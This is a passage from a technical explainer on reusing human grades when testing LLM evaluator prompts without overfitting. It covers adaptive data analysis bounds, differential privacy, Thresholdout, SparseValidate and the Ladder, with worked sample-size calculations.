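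| Evaluators | Grades | Best single evaluator | Vote | Vote on new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 60% | 66% | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 62% | 79% | 50% |
| 400 | 100 | 65% | 94% | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 54% | 60% | 50% |

Four times as many evaluators add only 3 points to the best single score, but they add 15 points to the vote.

The shop has run 101 tests, counting the vote. The fixed-list correction for 101 candidates has a half-width of about 20 points, which would put the vote's true agreement at 58% or more. The correction is supposed to fail at most 5% of the time, but here it would fail in nearly every repetition. The shop used the grades to decide which of the 100 evaluators to reverse, so the vote was one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible votes. A union bound over all of them is valid, but its half-width is 60 points. Reducing that to 10 points would take about 3,650 grades, compared with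 about 415 for a fixed list of 101.

Only the last of the 101 tests was adaptive. The first 100 were a fixed list.

### Freedman's paradox

*Guilt Free Data Reuse* describes a similar demonstration that the statistician David Freedman published in 1983. He simulated a variable that had no relationship to any of many others, and fitted an equation to predict it from them. He then dropped the variables that didn't look statistically significant and fitted the equation again to the rest. The second equation appeared to show significant relationships, though none existed.

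*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) works out a simple version. An analyst has n samples of d unrelated measurements, all noise with a true average of zero. The analyst checks whether each measurement's sample average is above or below zero, then combines all the measurements, giving each the sign of its sample average. The combination's true average is zero, but its sample average is expected to be √(2d/(πn)). The same expression appears in the coin-flip formula, with evaluators in place of measurements.

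Nakkiran and Błasiok use a similar example to show how badly a fixed-list correction can underestimate the data needed. A researcher who plans d + 1 tests and treats them as a fixed list collects a sample whose size n is proportional to log d. The first d tests find only weak correlations. The last test combines them into a correlation of about √(d/n), which is far above the threshold for significance when d is large. Testing each hypothesis on a different random subset of the same data doesn't help, so scoring every new prompt on a random half of the shop's grades wouldn't make the scores safe.

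Nobody in these examples cheats, and Nakkiran and Błasiok say the second could describe an honest scientist who wasn't careful enough. A team makes the same mistake if it writes thirty narrow checks, keeps the ones that seem to track the human grades, and scores the combination on the same grades.

### How error grows with the number of queries

Researchers study this problem by counting queries. A query is a request for the average of a bounded function over the data, such as one candidate's agreement. The analyst asks k queries about n independent samples, and the error is the largest gap between any answer and the true population average. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, set out the main rates for fixed and adaptive queries, which leave out constant factors:

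| Queries and answers | Largest error | Grades needed for a given accuracy grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, raw averages | √(log k/n) | log k |
| Adaptive, raw averages | √(k/n) | k |
| Adaptive, averages plus noise | k^(1/4)/√n | √k |

We can derive the rate for raw averages, up to a logarithmic factor, by counting the possible histories of answers. If each answer can take n + 1 values, k answers allow (n + 1)^k histories. The union bound uses the logarithm of that number, k log(n + 1), which is proportional to k. In the worst case, then, reusing one set of grades with raw scores requires about as many grades in total as collecting a new batch for every query.

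A single adaptive step can cause the jump from log k to k, as it did with the coins. Liu and colleagues count rounds of adaptivity, where a round is a batch of queries that don't depend on one another's answers. The vote has two rounds. For r rounds, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* gives a method that needs a number of samples proportional to r log k. A team that knows where its rounds begin can get the same rate by using a new set of grades for each round. A team that revises twice needs few extra grades, but one that revises after every score needs many.

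The noise in the table's last row comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one data point can change the probability of any result a procedure releases. Formally, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one point, and any set of results O:

P(result from S is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(result from S′ is in O) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that no single grade has much effect on the released scores. Researchers invented this definition to protect the privacy of people in databases, but it also limits overfitting. If a developer sees only differentially private scores, whatever prompt the developer writes next is differentially private too, because processing the released scores can't reveal more about the grades. Dwork and colleagues proved that the sample average of any query chosen this way is probably close to its population average.

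In the coin example, suppose software adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to each score before anyone sees it. The shop then reverses many evaluators that actually agreed with more than half the grades. The evaluators' average after reversal falls from 54% to 51.8%, and the vote's agreement with the grades falls from 79% to 64%. But every score the shop sees is now off by about 10 points, and with 100 grades the protection isn't worth that loss of accuracy. With 10,000 grades and 10,000 evaluators, noise of only 5 points lowers the vote's agreement from 79% to 53%.

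### The limits of any method

When noise is added to the answers, the number of queries that can be answered accurately can grow roughly with n². *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries in general. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to n², so adding noise is close to the best an efficient method can do.

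Both proofs construct an adversary that knows the population but not which n items are in the sample. The adversary works out the sample from the answers, using a technique designed to catch film pirates. A company gives each customer a slightly different copy, so that it can trace a pirated copy to at least one culprit even if several customers combine theirs. In the proofs, the sampled items correspond to the pirates and the answers to the pirated copy. Hardt and Ullman's adversary identifies one item with roughly n² queries, then starts again for the next, so it needs about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's adversary works like a company that releases a series in episodes and cuts off each pirate it catches, and it needs only about n² queries in total. Once the adversary knows the sample, it can easily write a query whose sample average is misleading.

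These results assume that the method answering the queries has limited computing power, because the adversary encrypts each query so that the method can read its values only for items in the sample. The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. The results also assume that the number of possible data points is very large compared with n, which is easily true of text. If the data have about n² dimensions, Steinke and Ullman's limit applies even to methods with unlimited computing power.

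The least realistic assumption is that the adversary knows the population, since a team that knew its population wouldn't need a sample. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) removes this assumption by separating the analyst from whoever picks the population, and answering more than about n² queries is still hard.

The n² rate leaves out constants, so it doesn't imply that 100 grades can support 10,000 tests. To keep a vote of 10,000 coin-flipping evaluators within 10 points of the truth on 100 grades, the noise would need a standard deviation of more than 150 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

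Newer work mostly confirms these limits. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) shows that methods based on differential privacy are nearly optimal, even with unlimited computing power, if their answers must be accurate for both the sample and the population. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any method that uses no randomness after about n log n queries. Rounding scores is a poor substitute for adding noise, because a coin-flipping evaluator's score, rounded to the nearest 5 points, still usually shows which side of 50% it was on. Cohen and colleagues also cite a recent proof that correlated samples can lower the limit from about n² to about n, which matters to a team whose graded outputs resemble one another.

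*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) is more encouraging for evaluators. It gives an efficient method whose sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries when the inputs come from a known source and only the labels are unknown. The shop is nearly in that position, since it can generate as many descriptions as it likes and lacks only the grades. But the sample size also grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many grades instead of the usual 4. On Huh's scale, an error of 5 points of agreement is ε = 0.1, which makes 1/ε⁴ equal to 10,000, so the method would need far more grades than most teams have. It also works only if developers see its answers and not the grades themselves, so they could not read the disagreements.

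### Developers who aren't adversaries

A developer fixing a prompt isn't trying to reconstruct the sample, and scores on reused benchmarks have often held up better than the worst case suggests. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) call this objection the "knee jerk reaction" to pessimistic bounds and try to make it precise. They model the analyst's knowledge as a state that each new answer updates, and restrict how that state can change.

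Their progressive analyst gradually forgets. Each round shrinks the influence of everything learned earlier to at most a fraction λ of what it was. For one query per round, the error after t rounds is then on the order of:

√(K × log t/n), with K = log(1/(1 − λ))/log(1/λ)

If λ stays constant across rounds, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, as it does for a fixed list. The proof replaces the analyst with one who remembers only the last few answers, and shows that the two almost always behave alike. Zrnic and Hardt also define a conservative analyst, who gives each new answer less weight than the one before, and prove a similar result when the answers include noise.

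K rises steeply with memory, from 1 when λ is 0.5 to about 22 when λ is 0.9 and about 458 when λ is 0.99. The number of grades needed rises in proportion to K. The guarantee doesn't cover the coin-flip vote because the vote gives all 100 earlier results equal weight. A person who rewrites a prompt from a vague memory of last week's scores may well be progressive, though it is hard to see how a team would measure its own λ. A coding agent that keeps a full log of every version and score need not give older results less weight.

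Developers who react mainly to clear improvements over the current best have some protection against overfitting, but *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when there are several scores. With one score, a leaderboard that reveals only new records needs a number of examples that grows with log k, even if the submissions are adaptive. With several scores, a candidate can be the best on one weighting of the criteria but not on another, so many more submissions count as records. If users can choose any weighting, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and reaches √k once the number of criteria is proportional to log k. Teams that track coverage and false failures separately for every criterion get this richer feedback.

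Allouah and Duchi tested the weakness on four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They submitted thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one of two models, and used the feedback to build a final router by majority vote. In one version, they saw only new records on the overall score. In the other, they saw the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. They then compared the best overall scores on the reused questions with scores on held-out ones. The gap, taken at the 90th percentile of 250 trials and averaged over the benchmarks, was 4.1 points with overall records and 8.4 points with task scores. The final router came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones in 49% of trials with overall records and 95% with task scores. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah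 and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem.

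## The reusable holdout: how it works and how many grades it needs

Adding noise to every score reduces overfitting to the grades, but it also makes the scores less precise for evaluators that haven't overfitted. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues proposed a more selective method, the reusable holdout. The developer works freely on one set of grades. Software keeps a second set hidden, checks each result against it, and gives a noisy correction only when the two sets disagree. The method's guarantee is based on differential privacy.

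### Why differential privacy limits overfitting

Differential privacy, as defined in the last section, limits how much one data point can change the probability of any result to a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Suppose the shop has 10,000 grades and releases an evaluator's agreement with random noise added. Changing one grade moves the agreement by 0.01 percentage points. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve whose height falls by a factor of e for each additional distance, called the scale, from zero. If the scale is 5 points, shifting the curve by 0.01 points makes any result at most e^(0.01/5) times as likely, so ε is 0.002. Releasing the exact score provides no such limit, because changing one grade makes the old score impossible and a new one certain.

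*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives a short proof that this prevents overfitting on average. Suppose a private procedure reads the grades and produces an evaluator. If the shop had replaced any one of the graded descriptions, say number 17, with a new one before running the procedure, the resulting evaluator would have been built without the old number 17. On average, its chance of matching the old number 17's grade would therefore equal its true agreement rate.

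In the real run, number 17 was in the data. The two runs differ only in that data point, so the chance of a match in the real run is at most e^ε times the chance in the imagined one, plus δ. The same is true of every other description, and the expected sample agreement is the average of these chances. Because the result hardly depends on any single description, sample agreement can exceed true agreement by at most e^ε − 1 + δ on average. For one noisy score with ε = 0.002, that is 0.2 points.

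An average still leaves room for occasional disasters. For procedures with δ = 0, which researchers call pure differential privacy, *Guilt Free Data Reuse* gives a bound on those too:

P(sample and true agreement differ by more than ε) ≤ 6 × exp(−ε²n)

A 10-point gap at 95% confidence requires 479 grades by this formula, compared with 185 for an evaluator named in advance. The privacy requirement alone therefore adds few grades compared with the number needed to keep the answers useful after adding enough noise to meet it.

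Prompts that a developer writes from private scores alone are also private, as the last section explained. Researchers call this property post-processing. Because of it, the shop doesn't need to know how its developer comes up with new prompts.

A second property, composition, sets the price of repeated use. If a developer sees several private results, their ε values add up, even when each result influences the next question. After 100 scores with ε = 0.002 each, the total is 0.2, and the limit on average overfitting has risen from 0.2 points to 22. A sharper rule allows for the fact that the small leaks partly cancel. For m results with the same ε, and any extra allowance δ′, the total is:

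Total ε = ε × √(2m × ln(1/δ′)) + mε × (e^ε − 1)

With δ′ = 0.001, the total for the same 100 scores is 0.075, which limits average overfitting to about 8 points. The square root in this rule causes the √k growth in the last section's table.

### Thresholdout, line by line

The reusable holdout algorithm is called Thresholdout. Its parts correspond to the shop's work as follows:

| In the algorithm | For the shop |
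|---|---|
| Training set | The selection set, which the developer can read in full |
| Holdout set | Grades that only the software can see |
| Query | A candidate evaluator, scored 1 for each match and 0 for each mismatch |
| Threshold T | The gap between the two agreement figures that the shop will tolerate |
| Noise rate σ | The scale of the random noise |
| Budget B | The number of corrections the software will give |

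Before the first query, the software adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold T. For each evaluator that the developer submits, it then does the following:

1. If the budget is used up, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise, it computes the evaluator's agreement on both sets and takes the difference, ignoring the sign.
3. It compares that difference with the noisy threshold plus another random draw, of scale 4σ.
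4. If the difference is no larger, it returns the agreement on the selection set, unchanged.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the agreement on the holdout plus noise of scale σ, subtracts one from the budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.

(The introduction to the paper describes the correction as the training average plus noise. The algorithm and the proof both use the holdout average.)

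Suppose the shop has 1,000 grades in each set, a threshold of 5 points, a noise rate of 0.5 points and a budget of one. The first random draw raises the threshold to 5.6. The developer submits three evaluators:

| | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Third evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on selection set | 82% | 91% | 88% |
| Agreement on holdout, hidden | 79% | 80% | 87% |
| Difference | 3 points | 11 points | 1 point |
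| Random draw for the comparison | −1.2 | +0.9 | none |
| Level the difference must exceed | 4.4 points | 6.5 points | none |
| Answer | 82% | 79.7% | refused |

For the first evaluator, the difference of 3 points is below 4.4, so the software returns 82%. The developer already had that number and learns only that the holdout figure is close to it. The second evaluator is a new prompt that includes a dozen disagreements from the selection set. The difference is 11 points, so the software adds random noise of −0.3 to the holdout figure of 80% and returns 79.7%. That correction uses up the budget, so the software can't confirm the third evaluator, even though that evaluator is fine.

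The developer can read every disagreement in the selection set, including those behind the 91%, but must never see the holdout grades or the verdicts on them.

### Why confirmations are almost free

Thresholdout uses a standard tool from differential privacy, the sparse vector algorithm, which checks a long series of values against a noisy threshold. Its privacy cost depends on how many values exceed the threshold and not on how many it checks. Dwork and colleagues calculate that Thresholdout as a whole has:

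ε = 2B/(σn)

Half of this comes from the comparisons and half from the noisy corrections. The number of queries doesn't appear and matters only indirectly. More queries mean more random draws, so a large one is more likely, and the shop has to choose a smaller σ to keep them all within bounds.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, by Dwork and colleagues, gives an earlier algorithm with a similar advantage. Adaptivity increases the amount of data the algorithm needs only when it causes overfitting, and the analyst needn't know in advance which step will cause it.

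The guarantee needs the selection set only for a first guess at each evaluator's agreement, and guesses from any other source would also work. A one-sided version of the method uses the budget only when the first guess is too high. That would suit the shop, which has little reason to use a correction to learn that an evaluator is better than it looked.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let τ be the error the shop will tolerate, β the accepted risk of failure and m the number of queries. The main guarantee for Thresholdout, Theorem 25 in the paper, has these conditions:

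- The n holdout items are independent draws from the population. The selection set can be any data.
- Each query is the average of a function with values between 0 and 1, such as agreement.
- The developer may choose each query in light of the selection set and all earlier answers, but has no access to the holdout except through Thresholdout.
- The shop fixes m and B in advance, with B no larger than m.
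- The threshold is T = 3τ/4, and the noise rate is σ = τ/(96 × ln(4m/β)).
- The holdout is at least as large as the smaller of two sample sizes, n₀ and n₁.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true population value until the developer has seriously overfitted B times. Overfitting counts as serious when an evaluator's agreement on the selection set differs from its true agreement by more than τ/2.

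With a budget of one, this wording covers only the queries before the first serious overfit. But the proof shows that, with the same probability, every answer Thresholdout gives is within τ of the truth, including the correction that exhausts the budget.

The two sample sizes are:

n₀ = the larger of 2B/(σ × τ/8) and ln(12m/β)/(τ/8)²

n₁ = 80 × √(B × ln(16m/(τβ)))/(σ × τ/8)

The first uses pure differential privacy and grows in proportion to the budget. The second allows a positive δ and grows with the square root of the budget, but its constant is so large that it is smaller than the first only when the budget reaches tens of thousands of corrections.

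### Calculating the number of grades

Suppose the shop wants to test 20 evaluators, get every answer within 10 points of the truth, and be 95% confident. It allows a single correction. Then τ = 0.1, m = 20, B = 1 and β = 0.05:

σ = 0.1/(96 × ln(1,600)) = 0.1/(96 × 7.38) = 0.000141

n₀ = 2/(0.000141 × 0.0125) ≈ 1,130,000

The other part of n₀ is about 54,000, and n₁ is about 151 million, so the shop needs about 1.1 million holdout grades, plus its selection set. If its employee graded one description every ten seconds for eight hours a day, the holdout grades alone would take more than a year without a day off.

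The number is so large because of how the proof divides the 10 points of permitted error. It allots 7.5 points to the threshold, 1.25 to the random draws in the comparison, and 1.25 to the difference between the holdout and the population. To keep the noise in 20 comparisons within 1.25 points, the proof sets σ at about 0.014 points. Noise that small can hide the effect of a single grade only if the holdout is enormous.

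The number of grades required grows slowly with the number of queries. Querying 20,000 evaluators instead of 20 raises it from 1.1 million to 2.2 million. But each extra correction adds another 1.1 million, and halving the tolerance to 5 points quadruples the total.

Without Thresholdout, the shop could grade a new batch for each evaluator. At 335 grades per batch, 20 evaluators would need 6,700 grades. Using the theorem's constants, Thresholdout with one correction needs fewer grades than new batches only if the shop plans more than about 3,200 queries.

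Dwork and colleagues say the values the proof requires are not meant to be used directly. The calculation therefore shows how much the theorem can guarantee, and a real holdout might be reliable with far fewer grades.

### What later analyses save

Later researchers proved tighter bounds on how much privacy limits overfitting. Most of their explicit bounds are for the simpler method of adding noise to every score, so the savings are easiest to calculate for that method.

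Bassily and colleagues reduced the sample size needed for k queries from order √k/τ^2.5 to order √k/τ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a hypothetical monitor that has access to the population, runs the whole interaction on about 1/β separate samples, and selects the worst answer. If a single run had even a small chance of a bad error, the monitor would probably find one. But the monitor only processes private results, so it is private too. The argument about description 17 then shows that it can't find badly overfitted queries on average.

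The monitor argument leads to large constants. Bassily and colleagues' theorem requires ε to be no more than τ/64 and the noise to stay within τ/8. For 20 queries with a tolerance of 10 points, the theorem requires about 1.9 million grades.

*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) replaced the monitor with a different thought experiment. In it, after the developer has received all the answers, the grades are drawn again from all the samples that could have produced those answers, in proportion to their likelihood. The redrawn grades are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, so answers that were close to the real sample must also be close to the average over redrawn samples. Differential privacy keeps that average close to the population value, because the answers revealed little about any one grade. Adding the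 two gaps gives a bound of about 33,000 grades for the same 20 queries.

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) instead limits how much information the noisy answers carry about the sample. Its published formula gives a requirement of about 16,000 grades, but the formula's noise term is half what the stated noise implies. Doubling that term raises the requirement to about 28,000.

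Thresholdout itself gains less. Jung and colleagues have a version of their theorem for pure differential privacy, which can be combined with ε = 2B/(σn). With the σ from the original theorem, this doesn't reduce the number of grades needed, because e^ε − 1 alone uses up the 1.25 points allowed for the difference between holdout and population. A larger σ and the exact tail of the Laplace distribution lower the requirement from 1.1 million grades to about half a million, with the same 7.5-point threshold.

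Lowering the threshold to 5 points as well reduces the number of grades needed to about 130,000. Every answer would still be within 10 points of the truth, but an evaluator that had hardly overfitted could use up the shop's only correction. Rogers and colleagues also give a bound for Thresholdout, but it applies only when the threshold is below τ√β, which is 2.2 points here.

These are the requirements for 20 evaluators, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence:

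| Method | Grades |
|---|---|
| Fixed list, exact scores | 335 |
| A new batch for every evaluator | 6,700 |
| Noise on every score, Rogers and colleagues | 28,000 |
| Noise on every score, Jung and colleagues | 33,000 |
| Thresholdout with one correction, improved constants | 500,000 |
| Thresholdout with one correction, original theorem | 1,130,000 |
| Noise on every score, Bassily and colleagues | 1,900,000 |

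Every method except the fixed list permits adaptive choices, and of these, collecting new batches needs by far the fewest grades at this scale. Even with the bound of 28,000, adding noise to every score needs more grades than collecting new batches until the shop tests nearly 200 evaluators, and by then it needs about 85,000. Rogers and colleagues call the failure to beat such simple methods a major obstacle to practical adoption.

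### The synthetic experiments

Dwork and colleagues also tested Thresholdout on artificial data, with much looser settings than the theorem requires. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points. Each point had 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label chosen by a coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

The simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on the training and holdout sets. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlations had the same sign on both sets and were at least 1/√n in size, roughly one standard error. The analyst then combined the k attributes with the strongest training correlations into one classifier, weighting each by the sign of its correlation. This is close to the shop's vote of coin-flipping evaluators, except that the analyst had a holdout and used it twice, first to select attributes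 and then to test the classifier.

With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but did no better than chance on new data. The match between the first two scores would have reassured most people. These results are averages over 100 runs, so one unusual sample can't explain them.

The researchers then gave the analyst access to the holdout only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01. They used normal noise instead of Laplace noise because normal noise produces large values less often. The analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was a valid estimate. It could still be off by up to 4 points, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever that score differs from the holdout score by less than the threshold.

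A method could pass this test by rejecting everything, so a second experiment included a real signal. The researchers shifted the averages of 20 attributes by 0.06 in the direction of the label and left the other 9,980 as noise. A classifier that used only those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, and its reported accuracy roughly matched its accuracy on new data.

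These results are much better than the theorem can guarantee. With a threshold of 0.04 and 10,000 queries, the original constants would require more than 7 million holdout points for a single correction, and the experiment had only 10,000 points. But the experiment tested only one way of overfitting, and an analyst trying to exploit Thresholdout might overfit more.

Rogers and colleagues looked for such an analyst. Using 5,000 data points, they used the answers to all earlier queries to design the most damaging final query they could. When they added noise to every answer, the attack caused errors within a factor of 2.5 of the proven limit, even with 50,000 queries, which means the limit can't be lowered much. Against Thresholdout, the errors were far below the limit, and more elaborate attacks caused errors of about the same size. Thresholdout may be much safer than anyone has proved, or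 there may be a stronger attack that nobody has found.

### Checking guesses instead of relying on constants

Rogers and colleagues' main proposal, Guess and Check, takes advantage of this difference between proof and practice. It also splits the data in two. The analyst can use any method, including Thresholdout, to guess an answer and a margin of error from the first part. The software then tests the guess on the second part. If the guess passes, the analyst receives it unchanged. If it fails, the analyst receives a rounded answer from the second part, and later guesses must pass a stricter test. The guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of passes, failures and rounded answers, so it holds however poor the guesses are.

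The researchers tested this with up to 40,000 queries. Most were random, but at every perfect square (the 4th, 9th, 16th and so on) the analyst asked a query built from earlier answers. Guess and Check supported more queries than the simple alternatives once there were about 2,000 data points. With at least 8,000 data points, using Thresholdout to make the guesses supported nearly 100 times as many queries as using noisy averages. In a run with 30,000 data points, only 4 of the 40,000 guesses failed.

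Some companies could collect 2,000 grades, but that is ten times the upper end of the 100 to 200 labels that Husain and Shankar recommend. With so few labels, sampling noise is a more basic problem for Thresholdout than its constants. Suppose the shop has 100 grades in each set and an evaluator whose true agreement is 80%. Even with no overfitting and no added noise, the evaluator's two scores will differ by more than 4 points, the threshold used in the experiments, about 43% of the time. A budget of one would therefore probably run out within the first two evaluators. A threshold of 12 points would reduce these false alarms to about 3%, but Thresholdout would then confirm an evaluator whose selection score was 12 points higher than its holdout score.

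## Checking a holdout while revealing only a few bits

Thresholdout needs so many grades mainly because it adds noise to its answers. A team can limit overfitting without noise by telling the developer very little about the holdout. If software answers each question with only yes or no, the developer can receive only a limited number of different sets of answers, and the team can correct for all of them.

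### The description-length argument

Suppose the shop hides 100 grades. Its developer submits ten versions of a prompt, and after each one the software reports only whether the version matched at least 80 of the hidden grades. The developer then writes an eleventh version.

Ten yes-or-no answers can come out in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. If we ran the project once for each possible set of answers, giving the developer those answers without looking at the grades, the eleventh prompts from these runs would form a list of at most 1,024 prompts. The list is fixed because it doesn't depend on the grades, and it includes the eleventh prompt the developer actually writes. The developer's choices may depend on mood or chance, as long as neither is related to the hidden grades.

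The description length is the number of bits needed to write down everything a procedure has revealed about the data. If it is k bits, at most 2ᵏ different prompts could have followed. Dwork and colleagues state the result for any kind of error. If the error has a probability of at most β for each prompt fixed in advance, its probability for the prompt the developer actually writes is at most 2ᵏ × β. Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality gives the half-width:

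t = √((k × ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

With the shop's ten answers and 100 grades, the half-width is 23 points at 95% confidence. It was 50 points in the earlier calculation with ten exact scores, because a score with 101 possible values carries about 6.7 bits. Each extra bit requires about 35 more grades to keep the half-width at 10 points, and about 139 more to keep it at 5 points.

The formula also shows why the developer can't read the disagreements on the holdout. A full list of them reveals every grade, so k equals n. The half-width then stays above 58 points no matter how many grades the shop collects.

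Dwork and colleagues connect this argument to differential privacy through max-information, which measures how much a released result can raise the probability of any particular sample. Releasing only a few bits keeps max-information low, and so does pure differential privacy. The bounds for each step can be added together, so one guarantee can cover a project that uses both methods.

### SparseValidate

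A yes-or-no answer reveals less than one bit on average if nearly all the answers are the same. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, their second method for reusing a holdout. The developer can ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether an evaluator fails some check. The team limits both the number of questions and the number of failures, and the software stops answering when the developer reaches either limit.

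In a series of 20 checks with no limit on failures, the first 19 can produce 2¹⁹, or 524,288, different sequences of passes and failures. If at most three can fail, only 1 + 19 + 171 + 969 = 1,160 sequences are possible.

SparseValidate can also answer questions that aren't about averages. For example, it can report whether an alignment score, which Thresholdout can't check directly, is below 0.75. The team only needs to know how often a prompt fixed in advance would get a misleading answer.

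To compare this closely with Thresholdout, suppose the shop wants to test 20 evaluators. For each one, the software reports whether agreement on the holdout differs from agreement on the selection set by more than 5 points, and it stops at the first failure. Until then every check has passed, so each step has only one possible history, and the 20 evaluators amount to a fixed list. About 1,340 holdout grades are enough to keep all 20 holdout scores within 5 points of the truth at 95% confidence. Every selection score that passes is then within 10 points of the truth. Thresholdout with the same threshold and one correction needed about 130,000 grades, even with improved constants.

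SparseValidate doesn't normally provide corrections. In this example, though, the software can release the failed evaluator's exact holdout score, because nobody will use the holdout again. If the developer wanted to continue, each correction would add to the description length. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset just for corrections, which is often more efficient.

### The Ladder

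Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply the same idea to machine learning competitions. Entrants on the competition site Kaggle submit predictions again and again and see their scores on a public leaderboard, so they can fit their entries to its hidden labels. The Ladder gives them less to work with. In terms of agreement, it works like this:

1. The organizer chooses a step size η, and the software remembers the best score it has announced.
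2. If a new submission beats that score by more than η, the software announces the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

With step size η, the announced score can rise only about 1/η times. A list of which submissions raised the score, with the new scores, records everything the entrant has learned. Blum and Hardt show that this list takes at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits after k submissions. With a suitable η, the error grows roughly as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Even if the k submissions are fixed in advance, no method can get the error below about √((log k)/n).

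The Ladder estimates only the best score so far and gives no score for a submission that fails to beat it. It therefore avoids the limit of about n² adaptive queries, which applies to methods that must answer every query accurately.

Blum and Hardt's count implies that 20 versions with a tolerance of 10 points would need about 28,000 grades. Their count is larger than necessary because it allows for about 30 improvements among 20 submissions. Counting only sequences in which the announced score never falls reduces the requirement to about 3,300 grades.

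Choosing η before a competition starts is hard, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version without it. That version uses an unproven rule of thumb, announcing a new score only when the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

Blum and Hardt attacked the Ladder with random submissions combined by majority vote, much like the shop's coin-flipping evaluators. On 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased and the Ladder only slightly. Random submissions seldom set records. Among 100 coin-flipping evaluators, no more than about five would do so on average, which leaves the attacker little to combine. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, and they hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the recalculation shows that the Ladder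 does no harm there but doesn't test whether it helps.

The guarantee assumes that each entrant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. A team has the same problem if four developers share a holdout, each separately tracks their own best score, and they tell each other their results.

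### One bit for each version

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and don't announce scores at all during the search. Before it starts, the team fixes T, the largest number of versions it will test, and J, the largest number of improvements it will allow. The software then does the following:

1. It scores each new version on the holdout and compares the result with the best so far.
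2. If the new score is higher, it replies "improved" and keeps the new version as the best.
3. Otherwise it replies "not improved".
4. It stops after T versions or J improvements, whichever comes first.

The first version has nothing to beat, so it always counts as an improvement. The later improvements can fall anywhere among the other T − 1 versions. The number of histories that could lead to the j-th improvement is therefore at most the number of ways to choose j − 1 versions out of T − 1:

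Nⱼ = (T − 1)!/((j − 1)! × (T − j)!)

With four versions, for example, the second improvement could be version 2, 3 or 4, so N₂ is 3. Each history fixes one prompt without any further look at the grades. Dividing the allowed risk δ equally among the J improvements gives the half-width at the j-th one:

tⱼ = √(ln(2 × Nⱼ × J/δ)/(2n))

All the intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 items, 50 versions and seven improvements, the half-width is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. About 14 million histories could lead to the seventh improvement, but allowing for all of them makes the interval only about twice as wide as the first.

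Suppose the shop plans to test 20 versions of an evaluator's prompt and allows four improvements, counting the first version. These are the half-widths at 95% confidence:

| Improvement | Possible histories | 200 grades | 1,000 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 11.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Second | 19 | 14.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Third | 171 | 16.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Fourth | 969 | 17.3 points | 7.7 points |

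With 200 grades, the half-width for a fixed list of 20 candidates would be 13 points. The freedom to revise after every answer therefore adds about 4 points to the shop's half-width, far less than it adds when the developer sees exact scores.

Bertran and colleagues also give a narrower interval for pass-or-fail data, which helps when agreement is high. If the fourth improvement matches 85% of the 200 grades, this interval raises the lower limit from 67.7% to 70.2%.

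The shop has to set both limits before the search starts and can look at the scores only after it ends. If the fourth improvement is version 9, the search ends there. An "improved" result can also be luck, because one extra match on the holdout is enough to produce it. The intervals limit how wrong each score can be, but they show that a later version is better than an earlier one only if the two intervals don't overlap.

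### Testing the idea with research agents

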